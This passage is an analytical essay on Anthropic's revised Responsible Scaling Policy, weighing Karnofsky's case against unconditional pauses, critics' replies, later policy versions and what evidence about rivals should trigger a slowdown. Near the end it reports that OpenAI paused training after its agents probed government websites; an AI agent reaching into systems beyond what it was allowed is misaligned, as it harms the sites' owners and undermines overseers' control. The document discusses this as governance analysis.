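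People generally understood Anthropic's old policy to require that the company's most capable future models be secure against theft by state-backed attackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of building such models within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that security in time without halting development, perhaps for years, or restricting it with similar effect.

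He also thought the penalty was distorting the measurements. Because the company would have to pause if it declared that a model had crossed a threshold, it was under enormous pressure to find that the model had not. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements, but he felt the pressure. Dellsén described the same temptation among scientists who have publicly predicted a result. This temptation is a good reason to have someone else make the measurement.

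Karnofsky's other main argument is that a developer can go a long time without being able to show that a risk is either low or high. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show convincingly that the risk of its models helping people make biological or chemical weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks that if Anthropic had paused as soon as it could no longer show the risk was low, others would have seen a false alarm and close competitors would have treated the pause as an opportunity. He also thinks Anthropic would have lost some of its standing to call for a general slowdown, because an offer to stop racing is most credible when it comes from the leader.

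He does think the old policy worked where its goals were ambitious but achievable. Anthropic made its models much harder to trick into helping with certain weapons because the policy gave many teams the same public target. The new policy is meant to keep this effect by setting such targets in a published roadmap. It also requires regular risk reports, in which the company can admit that a danger is high without triggering a penalty.

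### The critics' reply

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on. He does not demand that the company honour a pause that makes no sense, and he thinks it was right to announce the change before a threshold forced it to act. But he thinks a company can be right to break a promise and still owe something for having made it. If the commitment depended on what others did, Anthropic should have said so clearly at the start.

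Karnofsky answers part of this in advance by saying that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including when other developers did not accept similar commitments. But he concedes that people could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that. One critic, commenting on his essay on the forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind them in this way. If he is right, the misunderstanding existed inside the company too, and some staff may have joined or stayed because of it.

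Mowshowitz also points to a substantive change between the second and third versions. The second let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had crossed a threshold or was about to, because Anthropic's own contribution would then be small. The third lets Anthropic be the first to cross. He fears that the existence of less careful companies will become an almost universal excuse for going ahead whenever stopping would be expensive.

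Karnofsky agrees that keeping the old commitment would have hurt Anthropic, and says that declaring certain thresholds crossed could have been extremely damaging. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether this harm influenced the decision than about whether accepting it would have improved safety. Karnofsky thinks the benefit would have been modest or even negative. The critics answer that a promise to pause was bound to hurt the company when it took effect, and that Anthropic should have considered this before making it.

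Readers of Mowshowitz's essay disagreed about whether anyone could have written better thresholds in 2023. Anthropic had said its levels turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. One reader asked who had proposed clearer criteria that still looked good in hindsight, and said he knew of nobody. Another replied that finding such criteria was the builders' job, and that they should not do the work if they could not explain why it was safe. He was applying the burden of proof that the scientists proposed for mirror bacteria. Karnofsky would presumably answer that several companies are racing to build advanced AI, while nobody in a position to build a mirror cell seems eager to do so.

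Karnofsky has the stronger argument about an unconditional pause. If a pause would give the lead to a more reckless company, and the careful company could do more good by staying in the race, a promise to pause regardless of rivals could make everyone less safe. But this supports making the promise depend on evidence about rivals, and Anthropic still has to say what that evidence is.

He resists this next step. He believes a pause by one company could be right in some circumstances, and he has a private document describing them, which he may adapt for publication. He is not confident that he can turn those circumstances into firm conditions, because they depend on things like the political climate and who would find the evidence persuasive. He also thinks it is very hard to know how careful Anthropic's competitors are, or even how capable their unreleased models are, so a promise to pause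 without proof about competitors could commit Anthropic to something nobody thinks wise.

If Anthropic cannot tell how careful its competitors are, it also has less reason to be sure that they would be more reckless if they took the lead. Karnofsky writes that some companies close to the frontier would see a pause as an opportunity, but he declines to name them. That is understandable, since he works for a competitor, but without names outsiders cannot check the claim or notice if it stops being true.

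His objection is also mainly to binding commitments. A published list could create a presumption rather than a binding rule, and the private document could serve as its first draft. For now, the document cannot reassure anyone who has not seen it.

A dispute among the critics illustrates this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long opposed building superintelligence, said he had been right to call the policy empty. A reader looked for a written prediction and found none. Someone else remembered Yudkowsky making such predictions to Anthropic staff in 2024, with perhaps 30 people in the room. The first reader agreed that the people who were there should give him credit, but thought most others had little reason to.

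### Later versions and calls for a slower pace

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, goes a little further, stating that the company would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases that the appendix on competitors does not cover. Employees may find this useful to quote, but Anthropic was already free to pause, and a promise to consider pausing does not specify any condition that would require it.

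The two situations in which Anthropic would delay have not changed since February, but its definition of a highly capable model has. Under the July definition, a model qualified if Anthropic's models could replace its entire research staff at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress had doubled in speed, probably because AI was doing the research. For example, if a measure of AI development normally grew 9-fold in a year, doubling the speed would mean it grew 81-fold.

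Anthropic added that the second test would not be met if progress stayed constant only because AI tools were making up for a slowdown elsewhere. It explained that it wanted to detect a runaway acceleration, which is reasonable. But the commitments about competitors apply only to highly capable models, so a change that makes this level harder to reach also postpones when evidence about a rival could require a delay.

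Anthropic has made more progress on who sees the evidence. If it goes ahead with a high-risk system, it must publish a report comparing its models and safeguards with those of relevant competitors, as far as it knows them, and show the unredacted version to at least 200 employees. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company consults about changes to the policy, has been able to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The reviewers can publish their disagreements but cannot order a halt. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop former staff from raising safety concerns. Saunders said OpenAI's agreements had done this.

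Anthropic said in 2026 that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. Its own commitment to delay when it leads only partly meets this standard. Clear evidence of a lead would trigger the delay, and either a strong safety argument or the loss of the lead would lift it. Anthropic would decide on both, and no outsider has the power to rule that the company is ahead.

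In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it.

The evaluators could matter more for rival-threat justifications than the pledge suggests. Karnofsky objected to firm conditions about competitors mainly because Anthropic could not see inside those companies. Evaluators who worked inside each company and were trusted by all of them could report whether a competitor's safeguards were strong without revealing its secrets. Anthropic could then tell much more easily whether its second situation had arisen, and would find it harder to justify continuing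 by saying it did not know. But none of the three steps names a finding about a rival that would make a company slow down.

The Associated Press reported that OpenAI also paused training of its latest models that month, after its agents probed government websites, and that it would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards. In February, Karnofsky had predicted that no leading company would slow down significantly by itself because of a policy like Anthropic's. The pause is some evidence against that prediction, although OpenAI was responding to incidents and the pause may prove short. OpenAI paused because of danger in its own systems, while the threat from its rivals had not lessened.

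### What developers have said about their rivals

A search up to early October 2026 found no leading developer that had published what evidence about its rivals would end its reason to race. OpenAI nearly did in its 2018 Charter, but the two-year trigger there covered only a trustworthy rival that was close to winning. Anthropic's appendix lists two facts about competitors that would require the company to delay, but not what observations would establish them. Anthropic could also continue racing once it had made its safety case or matched its competitors' precautions.

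Companies have respectable reasons for some of this silence. If a company published how large a lead would make it stop, a competitor could exploit this by hiding its progress. Competition law may also prevent companies from agreeing with one another to restrict their products. Neither reason prevents a company from giving its conditions to an outside reviewer in confidence.

AI developers are in some ways better placed to write such conditions than the leaders of the Manhattan Project were. Groves had to wait for agents to search Germany, but AI companies sell their models, so anyone can test what a competitor has released. Anthropic could say, for example, that it will presume it has a significant lead if independent testers find that no competitor's released model has matched one of its own within nine months. It would need to allow for competitors' unreleased models, perhaps with help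 from the evaluators Amodei wants to place inside companies. I chose nine months arbitrarily, but any stated figure would let readers tell when Anthropic had to either slow down or explain why it was still racing.
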